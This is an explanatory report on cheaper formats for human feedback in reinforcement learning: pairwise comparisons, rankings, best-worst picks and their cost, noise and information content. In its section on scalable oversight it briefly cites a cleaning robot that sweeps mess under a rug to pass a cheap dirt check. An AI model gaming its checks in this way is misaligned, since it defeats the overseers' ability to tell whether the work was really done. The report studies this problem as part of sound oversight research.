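# Cheaper formats for human feedback: pairwise comparisons, rankings, grouped judgements, scores and demonstrations

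## Why human judgement is the bottleneck, and how feedback is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a machine-learning system on people's opinions of its behaviour. A person judges something the system has produced, such as a written answer or a short video clip of a simulated robot, and that judgement becomes a training signal. Developers use the method when nobody can write the goal as a formula. For example, a good summary or a backflip that looks right is hard to define in code but much easier to recognise.

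The *labeller* is the person who gives the judgement, and an *item* is the thing being judged. A *query* is one question to the labeller. The *policy* is the system being trained, which chooses actions or writes answers. Depending on the query's format, the labeller picks the better of two items, puts a handful in order, sorts whole groups, grades a single item, or demonstrates how the task should be done.

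All of these formats need human attention, which is limited. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that a policy learning a video game from scratch can need thousands of hours of play. People can't realistically watch and score all of it.

### The problem of scalable oversight

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) called this problem scalable oversight. In their version, the designer knows how to evaluate the system properly, if only by asking a person, but doing so often is impractical. The system then has to extrapolate from the few evaluated cases, and may do so badly.

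Their example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the designer would judge the robot by how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the designer relies on quicker checks, such as whether the user seems pleased on walking in or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. These signals usually track what matters, but a robot that sweeps the mess under a rug would pass the dirt check even though it would fail the longer inspection.

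The phrase has since gained a second meaning. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) uses it for the supervision of systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. In the 2016 problem, the labeller could judge correctly given enough time, but in the 2022 problem more time may not help. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) uses the phrase for both difficulties: frequent human evaluation costs too much, and some behaviour is too complex to evaluate. Faster formats help with the first difficulty but not the second, because a labeller who cannot tell whether a proof is correct will not do any better by ranking four proofs.

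The two meanings are easy to confuse in claims about practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI developer using scalable oversight protocols in production. This claim can only refer to the newer, more elaborate protocols, because plain human comparison is routine. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that pairwise preferences are now so common that people often treat "human feedback" and "human preferences" as synonyms.

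Cheaper formats are one of several responses to the limited supply of human judgement. Amodei and colleagues put most of their hopes in semi-supervised reinforcement learning, where the policy sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes but has to do well on all of them. In the active version, the policy can request the reward when that would teach it most. The cleaning robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of the long inspection fairly well, and later that a check for visible dirt predicts that answer. They also list distant supervision, in which people supply rough rules or aggregate facts about the system's decisions, and hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level agent learns from rare rewards and gives its sub-agents frequent synthetic ones.

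Later proposals rely more on AI. *The Oversight Game* (2025) lists debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge; iterated amplification, which breaks a hard task into subtasks that people can supervise; and feedback from an AI labeller instead of a person. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike describes the common theme as training AI systems to help people supervise, on the premise that evaluating an answer should be easier than producing it. Better query formats are still useful alongside these methods, because someone who labels only one episode in a hundred wants that label to be as informative as possible.

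How much of a bottleneck human judgement is depends on who does the labelling. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game took roughly five hours of human work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. They concluded that further savings in labels were already bringing diminishing returns. Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, instead assume that human time is the main practical bottleneck and that updating the policy takes negligible resources by comparison. Both can be right about their own setting. Someone paid the minimum wage can judge which simulated robot is walking better, but judging which of two programs has a security hole takes an expert, and labelling costs rise quickly for tasks like that.

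### From a judgement to a training signal

A labeller gives far too few answers to train a policy directly. The usual remedy is to train a second model, called a *reward model*, on those answers. It learns to predict how good a person would find an item, and its predictions are then used in place of the person's judgements. Leike, Krueger and colleagues use the term "reward modelling" for the whole process of learning a reward function from interaction with the user and then optimising it with reinforcement learning.

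1. The current policy produces items, and the training software selects some of them for a query.
2. The labeller judges them.
3. The software adjusts the reward model until its scores fit all the judgements gathered so far.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its items earn higher scores from the reward model.

Then the loop starts again with items from the improved policy. In Christiano and colleagues' set-up, these processes run in parallel, so training does not wait for the labeller. Fresh judgements matter because the policy keeps changing. A reward model trained only on early, clumsy behaviour has no good basis for scoring what comes later, and a policy optimised against its mistaken scores can end up behaving bizarrely.

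Step 3 needs an assumption about how people choose, since a labeller's answer is a choice and the reward model's output is a number. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of item A and r(B) for the score of item B. Then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where P(A beats B) is the probability that the labeller prefers A. Suppose r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability comes to 1/1.37, or 73%. So the labeller picks the better item about three times in four. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A leads by 3 it is 95%.

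In words, people usually choose the better option, but they make more mistakes when the options are close. Only the difference between scores matters, so 102 against 101 gives the same 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one will beat the other.

To fit the reward model, software adjusts its scores to reduce the total penalty across all judgements. The penalty for each judgement is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice, so less expected choices get larger penalties. If the model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the labeller chooses A and 1.31 when the labeller chooses B. An unexpected "B" therefore moves the two scores closer together, and a run of them reverses the order. The reward model is usually a neural network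 that computes scores from the content of the items, so each adjustment also changes its scores for items that nobody has judged, which is how the method saves human time.

The assumption is convenient, but it somewhat overstates how reliable people are. Under the formula, errors vanish as the gap in quality grows, yet a tired labeller can press the wrong button even on an easy question. Christiano and colleagues accounted for this by assuming a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. Half of those random answers are right, so the labeller still errs 5% of the time when one option is clearly better. A framework called reward-rational choice extends the same idea, that people choose sensibly but with some noise, to demonstrations and corrections.

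### Cost, noise and information

Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers and condensed the many standards they found for good feedback into seven. Of these, ease, precision and informativeness matter most for comparing formats. This report quantifies them as cost, noise and information.

**Labelling time** runs from the moment a query appears to the moment the labeller answers it. It includes reading (or watching) and deciding, which formats affect differently. Ranking four answers means reading four answers and gives six pairwise comparisons. Judging six separate pairs would mean reading twelve, though deciding on a ranking may be harder.

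The fixed part of the time a judgement takes can be surprisingly large. Christiano and colleagues found that with very short clips their labellers needed a while just to understand the situation, and that with longer clips the time grew roughly in line with clip length. They therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which the time was still proportional to length. These were one to two seconds long, and the average query took three to five seconds. For a pair of long written answers, reading would presumably take nearly all of the time.

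Time is an imperfect measure of effort, since two formats that take equally long may still differ in how many hours a person can keep them up. Metz and colleagues count mental strain as well as time when judging how easy a format is, and suggest tracking how response times change over a session as a sign of strain.

**Noise** is random error, measured by the error rate e, the share of answers that differ from the one the person would give with unlimited care. Researchers can't observe that ideal answer, so they ask the same question twice and look at how often the answers disagree. If each answer is independently wrong with probability e, the two disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). A 10% error rate produces 18% disagreement, and a 25% rate produces 37.5%.

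Repeating judgements does not reveal *bias*, or systematic error. Suppose labellers tend to favour the longer of two answers (Metz and colleagues list a preference for long or expert-sounding output among the known biases). They will agree with themselves and with each other, so the measured noise will be low, but the reward model will learn to score longer answers higher. Detecting this bias requires a reference set with trusted answers, and collecting more labels of the same kind will not remove it.

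**Information** is how much an answer reduces uncertainty about what the person wants. The unit is the bit, the amount in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely and the answer is certainly true. Noise eats into it. For an evenly balanced yes/no question with error rate e, the information in one answer is

1 − H(e) bits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

H(e) is the *entropy* of the error rate, the remaining uncertainty about whether a particular answer is wrong. With no errors, H is 0 and each answer gives a full bit of information. At a 50% error rate, H is 1 and each answer gives none, since a coin flip would do as well. The information drops steeply at first, so a labeller who is right 90% of the time already loses almost half of each bit.

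A slower labeller can provide more information per minute by making fewer errors. A labeller who answers every 3 seconds with 25% errors gives 20 answers a minute. H(0.25) is 0.81, so each answer carries 0.19 bits, for a total of about 3.8 bits a minute. A labeller who takes 5 seconds and makes 10% errors gives 12 answers a minute, but H(0.10) is 0.47, so each answer carries 0.53 bits, for a total of about 6.4 bits a minute. To match that, the faster labeller would have to reduce their error rate to about 18%.

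In that formula, "evenly balanced" means that the system assigns both answers the same probability before one arrives. This is the best kind of question to ask when errors are equally frequent in both directions. *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (2013) sets out this result for a noisy version of the parlour game. If the system already assigns a 90% probability to one item being better, an answer with a 10% error rate carries 0.21 bits, compared with 0.53 for an evenly balanced question.

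*Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017) proves that, however well the questions are chosen, each answer can yield only a limited number of bits under a fixed pattern of noise, and K answers can yield at most K times that limit. For a yes/no question with symmetric errors, the limit is exactly 1 − H(e) bits, where e is the error rate and H is the binary entropy function. Identifying one of 1,024 equally likely sets of preferences, for example, requires 10 bits. At a 10% error rate, that takes at least 19 answers, or 95 seconds at five seconds each. At a 25% error rate, it takes at least 53 answers, or 159 seconds at three seconds each.

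The weakness of this arithmetic is that it assumes the error rate e depends only on the labeller. Under Bradley-Terry, e also depends on the question, because labellers make more mistakes on close pairs. The table gives the error rate for several gaps in score, and the information in an answer when the system knows the size of the gap but has no idea which item is ahead.

| Gap in score | Labeller picks the better item | Error rate | Information per answer |
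|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 48% | 0.002 bits |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.16 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 0.47 bits |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 0.72 bits |

Answers to near-ties carry very little information, and it can take more than 500 of them to gather a single bit. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) show in *Asking Easy Questions* how a system can end up asking for such answers. In their example, a robot must learn how fast to reach for a plate, at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. It offers a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second because the answer would cut the range in half, but the user cannot tell the two speeds apart. Bıyık and colleagues trace the fault to a popular way of choosing questions, by how many hypotheses the answer should eliminate, and prove that two identical options get the top score on that measure.

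Their remedy is to choose questions by information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer minus the person's own uncertainty in answering. A good question is one whose answer the robot cannot predict but the person can easily give. The formula 1 − H(e) is a special case in which the robot's uncertainty is one bit and the person's is H(e).

An average error rate can therefore mislead. If half of the queries are so easy that labellers never make mistakes, and the other half are so close that they guess, the average error rate is 25%, which the formula converts to 0.19 bits per answer. But if the system can tell which queries are which, each easy answer gives one bit and each guess gives none, so the true average is 0.5 bits. Bits-per-minute figures based on a single error rate are therefore only a rough guide to which format is ahead, and a small lead is weak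 evidence that one format is better.

### Three ways of counting efficiency

Studies of feedback formats nearly all claim to save human effort, and they do not all count the same thing.

Some papers measure feedback by the number of queries. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), for example, aims to minimise the total number of questions the person has to answer. This measure suits studies of which question to ask next within one format, where every query takes about as long as any other. In comparisons across formats, it favours whichever format has the biggest queries.

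Feedback can also be counted per *derived pair*, a pairwise comparison that software computes from a larger answer. For example, if a labeller ranks A above B above C, the pair "A beats C" follows without a separate question. Zhang and colleagues let the labeller order whole groups of similar robot positions, then turn each ordering into every pair it implies. Five groups of 20 positions would give 4,000 pairs from one query, but Zhang and colleagues caution that many such pairs resemble one another and add little. There are only 120 ways to order five groups, so the order itself can carry at most 6.9 bits of information, though the labeller's choice of which positions to group together adds some more.

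The third count is per minute of human time, which is what an employer of labellers pays for. Zhang and colleagues use it for their main results. Bıyık and colleagues instead subtract a penalty for time from each query's information gain, and stop when the penalty outweighs the gain for every remaining query. Unlike a rate per minute, this requires someone to decide how many bits a second of a person's time is worth.

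The order of the formats can change depending on which of these counts is used. In the invented example below, ranking four answers takes 20 seconds and yields 2.5 bits, while a pairwise comparison takes 5 seconds and is wrong 10% of the time.

| Count | Pairwise comparison | Ranking of four |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per query | 0.53 | 2.5 |
| Bits per pair | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Bits per minute | 6.4 | 7.5 |

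The ranking gives many more bits than the comparison per query, fewer per pair, and slightly more per minute. If the labeller needs 30 seconds for the ranking, the first two rows don't change, but the ranking's rate in the last row falls to 5.0 bits a minute, which is lower than the comparison's.

Real experiments show similar gaps. Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as some earlier work that had people judge whole runs of behaviour, but used less than ten times as much human time because their clips were so short. They also report that longer clips improved the reward model more per clip but less per frame, so counting clips would favour longer clips and counting frames would favour shorter ones.

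Measuring feedback in minutes also has a weakness, because someone has to time the work. Zhang and colleagues timed a person using their grouped format for a few rounds, from when the display loaded to when the person submitted an ordering, and used the average. They assumed 3 seconds for each pairwise comparison, the lower end of what Christiano and colleagues had reported for video clips. They meant this to favour the comparisons, and it probably does, but changing the assumption by one second changes the total time for the comparisons by a third.

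## Pairwise comparison, the standard format

In a pairwise comparison, the labeller picks the better of two items. The current method goes back to Christiano and colleagues, who used it in 2017 to train simulated robots and Atari players. Other researchers had already trained systems on comparisons, but often on small problems where they could specify by hand which features of the behaviour mattered. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks to learn the features, which let them train robots with dozens of degrees of freedom.

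### A backflip in under an hour

Most of the labellers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read one or two sentences about the task and then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of short clips. For each pair, they could choose a clip, mark the two as equally good, or mark them as impossible to compare.

The first tests used tasks that already had a score, but the researchers hid it from the policy and used it only to check the results. With 700 comparisons for each of eight simulated robotics tasks, the policies came close to ones trained on the true score. The researchers also used 5,500 comparisons for each of seven Atari games, with mixed results. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning, because a policy that starts by playing at random rarely overtakes another car, and the labellers gave it credit for getting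 close. In Qbert, the policy trained on human feedback never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

To see how much human error mattered, Christiano and colleagues repeated the training with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. On most of the robotics tasks, a human answer was 50% to 100% as useful as one from the program. On the Atari games, 40% fewer answers from the program often worked about as well as the human answers. These estimates are rough because each task had only one run with human labellers, but they suggest that human error at most doubled the number of comparisons needed on most tasks.

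The method is meant for goals that have no score, and the best-known example is a backflip. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour in total, or under four seconds each. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to keep level with the traffic from about 1,300. The researchers labelled these three tasks themselves, and contractors might have needed more comparisons.

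### Comparing text takes minutes

Comparing text takes much longer. *Howzat?* (2024) gives the average reading speed for non-fiction as 238 words a minute. At that speed, two 400-word answers take over three minutes to read, and the labeller still has to choose between them. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports an average of 419 seconds, about seven minutes, for a plain choice between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. At that rate, the 900 comparisons used for the backflip would take about 105 hours.

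The time and price of a comparison vary widely with the material. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to train reward models, trained annotators took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), participants had 15 minutes to compare eight pairs of programs in a qualification test, but those who also had to write their reasons were expected to compare only six pairs an hour.

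In *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers spent 242 hours on about 3,000 judgements of legal work. Their time was worth $48,500, valued at $125 or $1,000 an hour depending on where the lawyers came from. Half of the judgements were comparisons and half were scores against a list of criteria, and the $48,500 is not broken down between the two.

The slowest comparisons come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI systems on professional work. Experienced professionals compared finished documents, slides, spreadsheets and similar work, and each comparison took over an hour on average. An expert needs about seven hours to do such work, so judging it was quicker than producing it, but still far too slow for gathering thousands of labels.

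The table lists these figures alongside the 2017 figures for video clips. Where a source gives only totals or planned workloads, the figure per comparison comes from dividing them.

| Items compared | Time per comparison | Cost per comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video clips of 1–2 seconds | 3–5 seconds | about $0.007 | Christiano and colleagues |
| Answers for training reward models | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | $0.10–0.70 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
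| Programs | about 2 minutes | about €0.90 | *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* |
| Programs, with written reasons | about 10 minutes | about €2.50 | *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* |
| Legal work (comparisons and scores together) | about 5 minutes | about $16 | *JudgmentBench* |
| Long answers to hard questions | 7 minutes | not given | *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* |
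| Professional documents and files | over an hour | not given | Patwardhan and colleagues |

Commissioning ordinary preference data today probably costs more than the Skywork figure. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) puts labour alone at $1.30 to $1.55 per sample, based on the cost of an earlier dataset of around 40,000 samples.

A short comparison time can also mean that the labeller is skimming. The educators in *Howzat?* compared hints for beginner programmers so quickly that they probably did not read most of the hints in full. They still agreed with one another fairly well, so skimming may be good enough for some material, though it would be likely to miss a single wrong figure in a contract.

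### Why pairs became the default

Pairwise comparison is popular partly because it is easy to explain. A labeller needs to know what counts as better, but not what separates a 6 from a 7. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that people who give scores can be generous or strict, and that their standards can drift over time. Comparisons avoid this problem, because a strict labeller who would take two points off everything still picks the same winner. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people gave them more consistently than scores.

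The answers are also easy to learn from. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each one is a yes/no outcome with a predicted probability, so fitting a reward model is much like training any two-category classifier. When every item has its own score, the fitting problem is convex, so the software cannot get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. Neural networks lack that guarantee, but developers can train them with the same loss function and standard tools.

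### What the answer leaves out

This simplicity limits each judgement to at most one bit of information, however long the labeller spent on it. A labeller who spends seven minutes reading two long answers will usually notice errors, omissions and good passages in both, but pressing A or B records almost none of that.

A pairwise comparison doesn't record the strength of the preference. "A is slightly better" and "A is far better" produce the same answer. The reward model can recover some of the difference from repeated comparisons, because people choose a much better item more consistently. If A beats B in 19 of 20 comparisons, the gap between their Bradley-Terry scores is about 2.9, and if A wins 15 of 20 it is about 1.1. But that takes 20 answers, and the labeller could have reported the strength of the preference after the first comparison.

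When a labeller marked two clips as equally good, Christiano and colleagues counted the tie as half a win for each. The penalty for a tie is smallest when the two scores are equal, so ties pull scores together. They found this useful as long as ties were not too common. If the labeller could not compare the clips, the researchers discarded the answer, and the time spent on it was wasted. If an interface offers only A or B, labellers who see no difference have to guess, which hides the problem.

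Near-identical pairs yield little, but very easy pairs can also be a poor use of time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot learning to walk. Early in training, most clips show it falling over. If labellers only say that standing beats lying on the ground, the robot will learn to stand still. To learn that moving forward matters, it also needs less obvious comparisons, such as crawling forward against lying still.

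### How the pairs connect the items

Some sets of pairs are also more informative than others for the same number of comparisons. Shah and colleagues quantified the difference. In their model, labellers make n comparisons between d items, each with an unknown quality w. The probability that item j beats item k is F((w_j − w_k)/σ), where F is an S-shaped curve and σ is the amount of noise. If F is the Bradley-Terry curve and σ = 1, this is the model described earlier.

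Their first result concerns the differences in quality between items that labellers compared. If the software fits the scores by maximum likelihood, then

average squared error in those differences ≈ C × σ² × d / n

where C depends on the shape of F and how far apart the true qualities can be, but not on the number of items or comparisons. The average gives more weight to pairs that labellers compared more often, as the journal version, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016), makes explicit. No other method can improve on this rate in the worst case. Twice as many items require twice as many comparisons for the same accuracy, and twice as much noise requires four times as many.

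This result holds for any set of pairs that links all the items. But developers usually want to know how any two items compare, including those that nobody put side by side. For that, the choice of pairs shown to labellers matters a great deal.

Suppose labellers make 9,900 comparisons among 100 items, and 100 answers about a pair measure the difference between its two items with a squared error of v. In a chain, labellers compare item 1 with item 2, item 2 with item 3, and so on, 100 times for each neighbouring pair. In a star, they compare one central item with each of the other 99, also 100 times per pair.

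- **Chain:** to compare item 1 with item 100, the software has to add up 99 differences, each with its own error, for a total of 99v. Two items picked at random are about 34 steps apart, so the typical error is 34v.
- **Star:** any two items other than the central one are two steps apart, so the error is 2v.

The chain would need about 17 times as many comparisons to match the star on a typical pair, and the gap widens as items are added. Shah and colleagues show that the total squared error of the scores scales as σ²d²/n for the star, which is the best possible rate. For a chain, the total is between the order of σ²d³/n and the order of σ²d⁴/n. Two large groups of items do just as badly if only one pair connects them, even when labellers have compared every pair within each group.

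In general, these results depend on λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that records how often labellers compared each pair. λ₂ is small when only a few of the compared pairs link one part of the set to the rest. The total squared error is at most of the order of σ²d/(λ₂n), so a set with a small λ₂ may need many more comparisons.

Adding up errors along the chain, as in the example, is exact if labellers state the size of each difference with some random error. Shah and colleagues conjectured that plain comparisons follow the same pattern up to a constant factor. Lee and Courtade later confirmed one direction of this conjecture in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, with a tighter lower limit on the error.

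Comparing every pair is also among the best designs, but 100 items have 4,950 pairs. When comparisons are scarce, Shah and colleagues recommend an *expander*, a design in which each item appears in only a few pairs but no group of items is poorly connected to the rest. They also tested several designs by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare the sizes of circles, the ages of people in photographs and the distances between cities. Comparing every pair generally gave the smallest error and the chain the largest, as the theory predicts.

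The theory applies only loosely to reward models for text. It treats each item's quality as a separate unknown, and labellers normally compare answers to the same question, so there may be no chain of comparisons linking answers to different questions. A reward model can still connect those answers through their content. For example, it can learn from one question that invented references are bad in any answer. How well it does this depends on the network and the variety of the data, as well as on the pairs compared.

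### Choosing the next pair

Shah and colleagues assumed that all the pairs are chosen in advance. Software that chooses each pair based on the answers so far may need fewer comparisons while keeping the simple format. The reduction could be large, because many pairs add very little. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set barely improved the reward model, whereas adding curated pairs kept improving it. This evidence is indirect, because curation can improve the labels as well as the choice of pairs.

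Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the same answers and used them to choose which pairs labellers would compare. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, had each model predict the winner of every pair, and showed labellers the pairs on which the predictions differed most.

Suppose that the three models give clip A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of beating clip B. The average is 50%, but their predictions differ widely, so an answer would show which model is closer to the truth. For another pair, the average is also 50%, but all three predict an even match, so an answer would be little better than a coin flip. Information gain, the measure that Bıyık and colleagues recommend, also separates the two cases. If the three models are equally credible, the information gain is 0.35 bits for the first pair and zero for the second.

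Choosing pairs by model disagreement gave mixed results. When Christiano and colleagues compared it with choosing pairs at random, it made performance worse on some tasks. They called it a crude approximation and suggested that the expected value of the information would be a better guide. Kompatscher and colleagues use disagreement only to suggest comparisons, because it shows where the models are uncertain but not whether the answer would matter to the person. For example, three models may disagree about a strange clip that the policy will never produce again.

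Another approach is the Swiss tournament, a chess format in which each round matches players with similar scores so far. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compared Swiss pairing with random pairing and proposed a variant called Swiss InfoGain. It values each possible pair at p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the first item wins, and prioritises the pairs with the highest values. The value is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one item has a 90% chance of winning.

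Their results come entirely from simulation. They created 100 imaginary items with qualities drawn from a bell curve, and a program chose between them with random errors and occasional ties. They then measured the correlation between the estimated and true qualities, where 1 would be perfect.

In the first experiment, most methods had about 550 comparisons. Comparing all 4,950 pairs gave a correlation of about 0.96, and Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos report that Swiss InfoGain beat this with a ninth of the comparisons. The ordinary Swiss tournament did less well but still beat random pairs with a Bradley-Terry fit. A second experiment covered budgets from 500 to 20,000 comparisons, with 100 runs for each method. Random pairs needed more than 17,500 comparisons to overtake Swiss InfoGain, which used fewer than 2,500 on average. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos base their claim of 86% greater efficiency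 on this difference.

The two experiments give very different figures for how many comparisons Swiss InfoGain uses. If the true number is closer to 2,500 than 550, the method saves about half of the 4,950 comparisons in a full round rather than eight-ninths. The larger figure seems more plausible. With 550 comparisons, each item takes part in only 11, and a rough Bradley-Terry calculation that ignores ties gives a best possible correlation of about 0.89. With 2,500, the same calculation gives 0.97.

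The pairing rule also has a weakness, because it gives the top value to any pair with p = 50%, whether the system has no information about the two items or good evidence that they are equal. Bıyık and colleagues found the same fault in the robot that asked about two indistinguishable speeds. It should matter little in the early rounds, when nearly everything is uncertain, but as the ratings improve, more of the pairs at 50% will be true near-ties.

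Christiano and colleagues normally chose pairs by disagreement between models and used random pairs as a check, although Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos say that they adopted random pairing and that it has been the uncontested standard since. The study by Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos did not test selection by disagreement, so beating random pairs does not show that a tournament would beat the other ways of choosing pairs.

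Each round of a tournament depends on the results of the previous one, whereas software can prepare random pairs before labelling starts. Tournaments also concentrate the work on a fixed set of items. With 2,500 comparisons among 100 items, each item appears 50 times, and at seven minutes per comparison the labelling would take about 290 hours. That might be worthwhile for ranking 100 important items as accurately as possible, but a reward model that has to score new answers would probably learn more from a wider variety of answers.

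A labeller who needs 419 seconds per comparison gives fewer than nine bits an hour, even with perfectly chosen pairs. But when the labellers in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* also marked passages in the two answers, they took 455 seconds, only 9% longer. Once someone has read both answers, a more detailed judgement may take very little extra time.

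## Ranking several items, or picking the best and worst

The labeller reads K items, usually between three and nine, and ranks them from best to worst. This makes good use of the labeller's reading, because someone who has read two answers needs to read only one more to compare a third with them. In lighter versions, the labeller picks only the best item, or the best and the worst.

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual view that rankings require more work from labellers than pairwise comparisons but provide more information. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends mostly on how long the items take to read or watch.

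### Ranking as repeated choice

The standard model of rankings, Plackett-Luce, extends the Bradley-Terry model to longer lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best of all the items, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. At each step, an item's chance of being picked is proportional to the exponential of its score.

Write r₁ for the score of the item that the labeller put first, r₂ for the one in second place, and so on down to r_K. Then

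P(ranking) = ∏ₖ exp(rₖ) / (exp(rₖ) + exp(rₖ₊₁) + … + exp(r_K))

where the product runs over every place in the list, from k = 1 to K. With two items, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Suppose items A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The labeller puts A first with probability 7.39/11.11, or 67%, and then prefers B to C with probability 2.72/3.72, or 73%. The labeller therefore produces the correct order with probability 0.67 × 0.73, or about 49%. The most likely mistake is swapping A and B (22%), followed by swapping B and C (18%). The labeller reverses the whole order 2% of the time.

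People may not rank this way; someone might start by throwing out the worst item, for example. But the model gives every possible order a probability, so software can fit a reward model to rankings just as it does to pairs. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability of the order the person gave. In the example, the penalty is 0.72 for the correct order and 3.72 for the complete reversal.

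### How much of the order to ask for

The table shows the most information each kind of answer can give about four items, assuming every possible answer is equally likely beforehand and the labeller makes no mistakes.

| The labeller gives | Possible answers | Most it can carry | Pairs it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best item | 4 | 2 bits | 3 of 6 |
| The best and the worst | 12 | 3.6 bits | 5 of 6 |
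| The full ranking | 24 | 4.6 bits | 6 of 6 |

The labeller has to read all four items even to pick the best one, so asking only for the best wastes much of the reading. Asking for the worst as well adds 1.6 bits of information and leaves only the middle two items unordered.

In best-worst scaling, labellers pick the best and worst items from each of many overlapping sets. The simplest score for an item is the share of its appearances in which labellers picked it as best, minus the share in which they picked it as worst. An item that appears in eight sets and is picked as best in five and worst in one scores 0.5. Like pairwise comparison, best-worst scaling does not need a shared rating scale.

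Picking the best and worst items is also easier to get right than ranking them all. If four items have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a labeller who follows the Plackett-Luce model gets the whole order right 31% of the time, but identifies both the best and worst 45% of the time. However, the longer the list, the more information a full ranking adds. With nine items, picking the best and worst determines the order of only 15 of the 36 pairs and provides at most 6.2 bits of information, while a full ranking can provide 18.5.

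Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) compared full rankings with picking the best option in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. Their system, DemPref, also learns from demonstrations, but they left those out of this experiment. In a driving simulator and a lunar landing game, they chose a set of true preferences and had a program answer 25 queries based on them. Each query offered three or five behaviours, and the program either ranked them all or picked the best. They repeated each condition eight times and measured how closely the learned preferences matched the true ones.

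Rankings did significantly better with both three and five options. A ranking of three also did as well as a single choice among five. This fits a count of bits better than a count of pairs. Choosing one of five gives the order of four pairs and ranking three gives the order of only three, but the choice can carry at most 2.3 bits and the ranking 2.6. A person ranking three would also have had two fewer clips to watch. However, the experiment didn't measure human errors, because a program gave the answers.

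### Why six derived pairs are not six answers

A ranking of four items gives six derived pairs, but it carries less information than six separate pairwise comparisons. Some of the derived pairs follow from others, so together they can carry at most 4.6 bits, while six comparisons between twelve unrelated items could carry six.

One mistake in a ranking can also make several of the derived pairs wrong. Suppose a labeller overlooks an invented reference in answer D and ranks D first when it should be last. The three derived pairs that include D, out of six, are then wrong. If people had judged the six pairs separately, someone might have noticed the reference in at least one of those three.

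The three items with scores of 2, 1 and 0 show how much this matters under the Plackett-Luce model. Suppose the software has the three scores but not which item each belongs to. One pairwise comparison then gives 0.26 bits of information on average. Comparing all three pairs separately, with independent errors, gives 0.73 bits, while a ranking gives 0.62, or about 85% as much. The labeller reads three items for the ranking instead of six, so it gives more information per item read. However, the model doesn't account for oversights like the invented reference, which would reduce the information from the ranking.

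### When ranking saves time

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a labeller needs 60 seconds to read each text, 10 seconds to choose between two, and 60 seconds to sort four. Ignoring errors,

- **ranking four texts** takes 4 × 60 + 60 = 300 seconds and gives up to 4.6 bits, or 0.92 bits a minute;
- **comparing two texts** takes 2 × 60 + 10 = 130 seconds and gives up to 1 bit, or 0.46 bits a minute.

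Ranking is twice as fast here, and it would still be faster if the assumptions were well off. The two formats would take the same time only if sorting took nearly six minutes.

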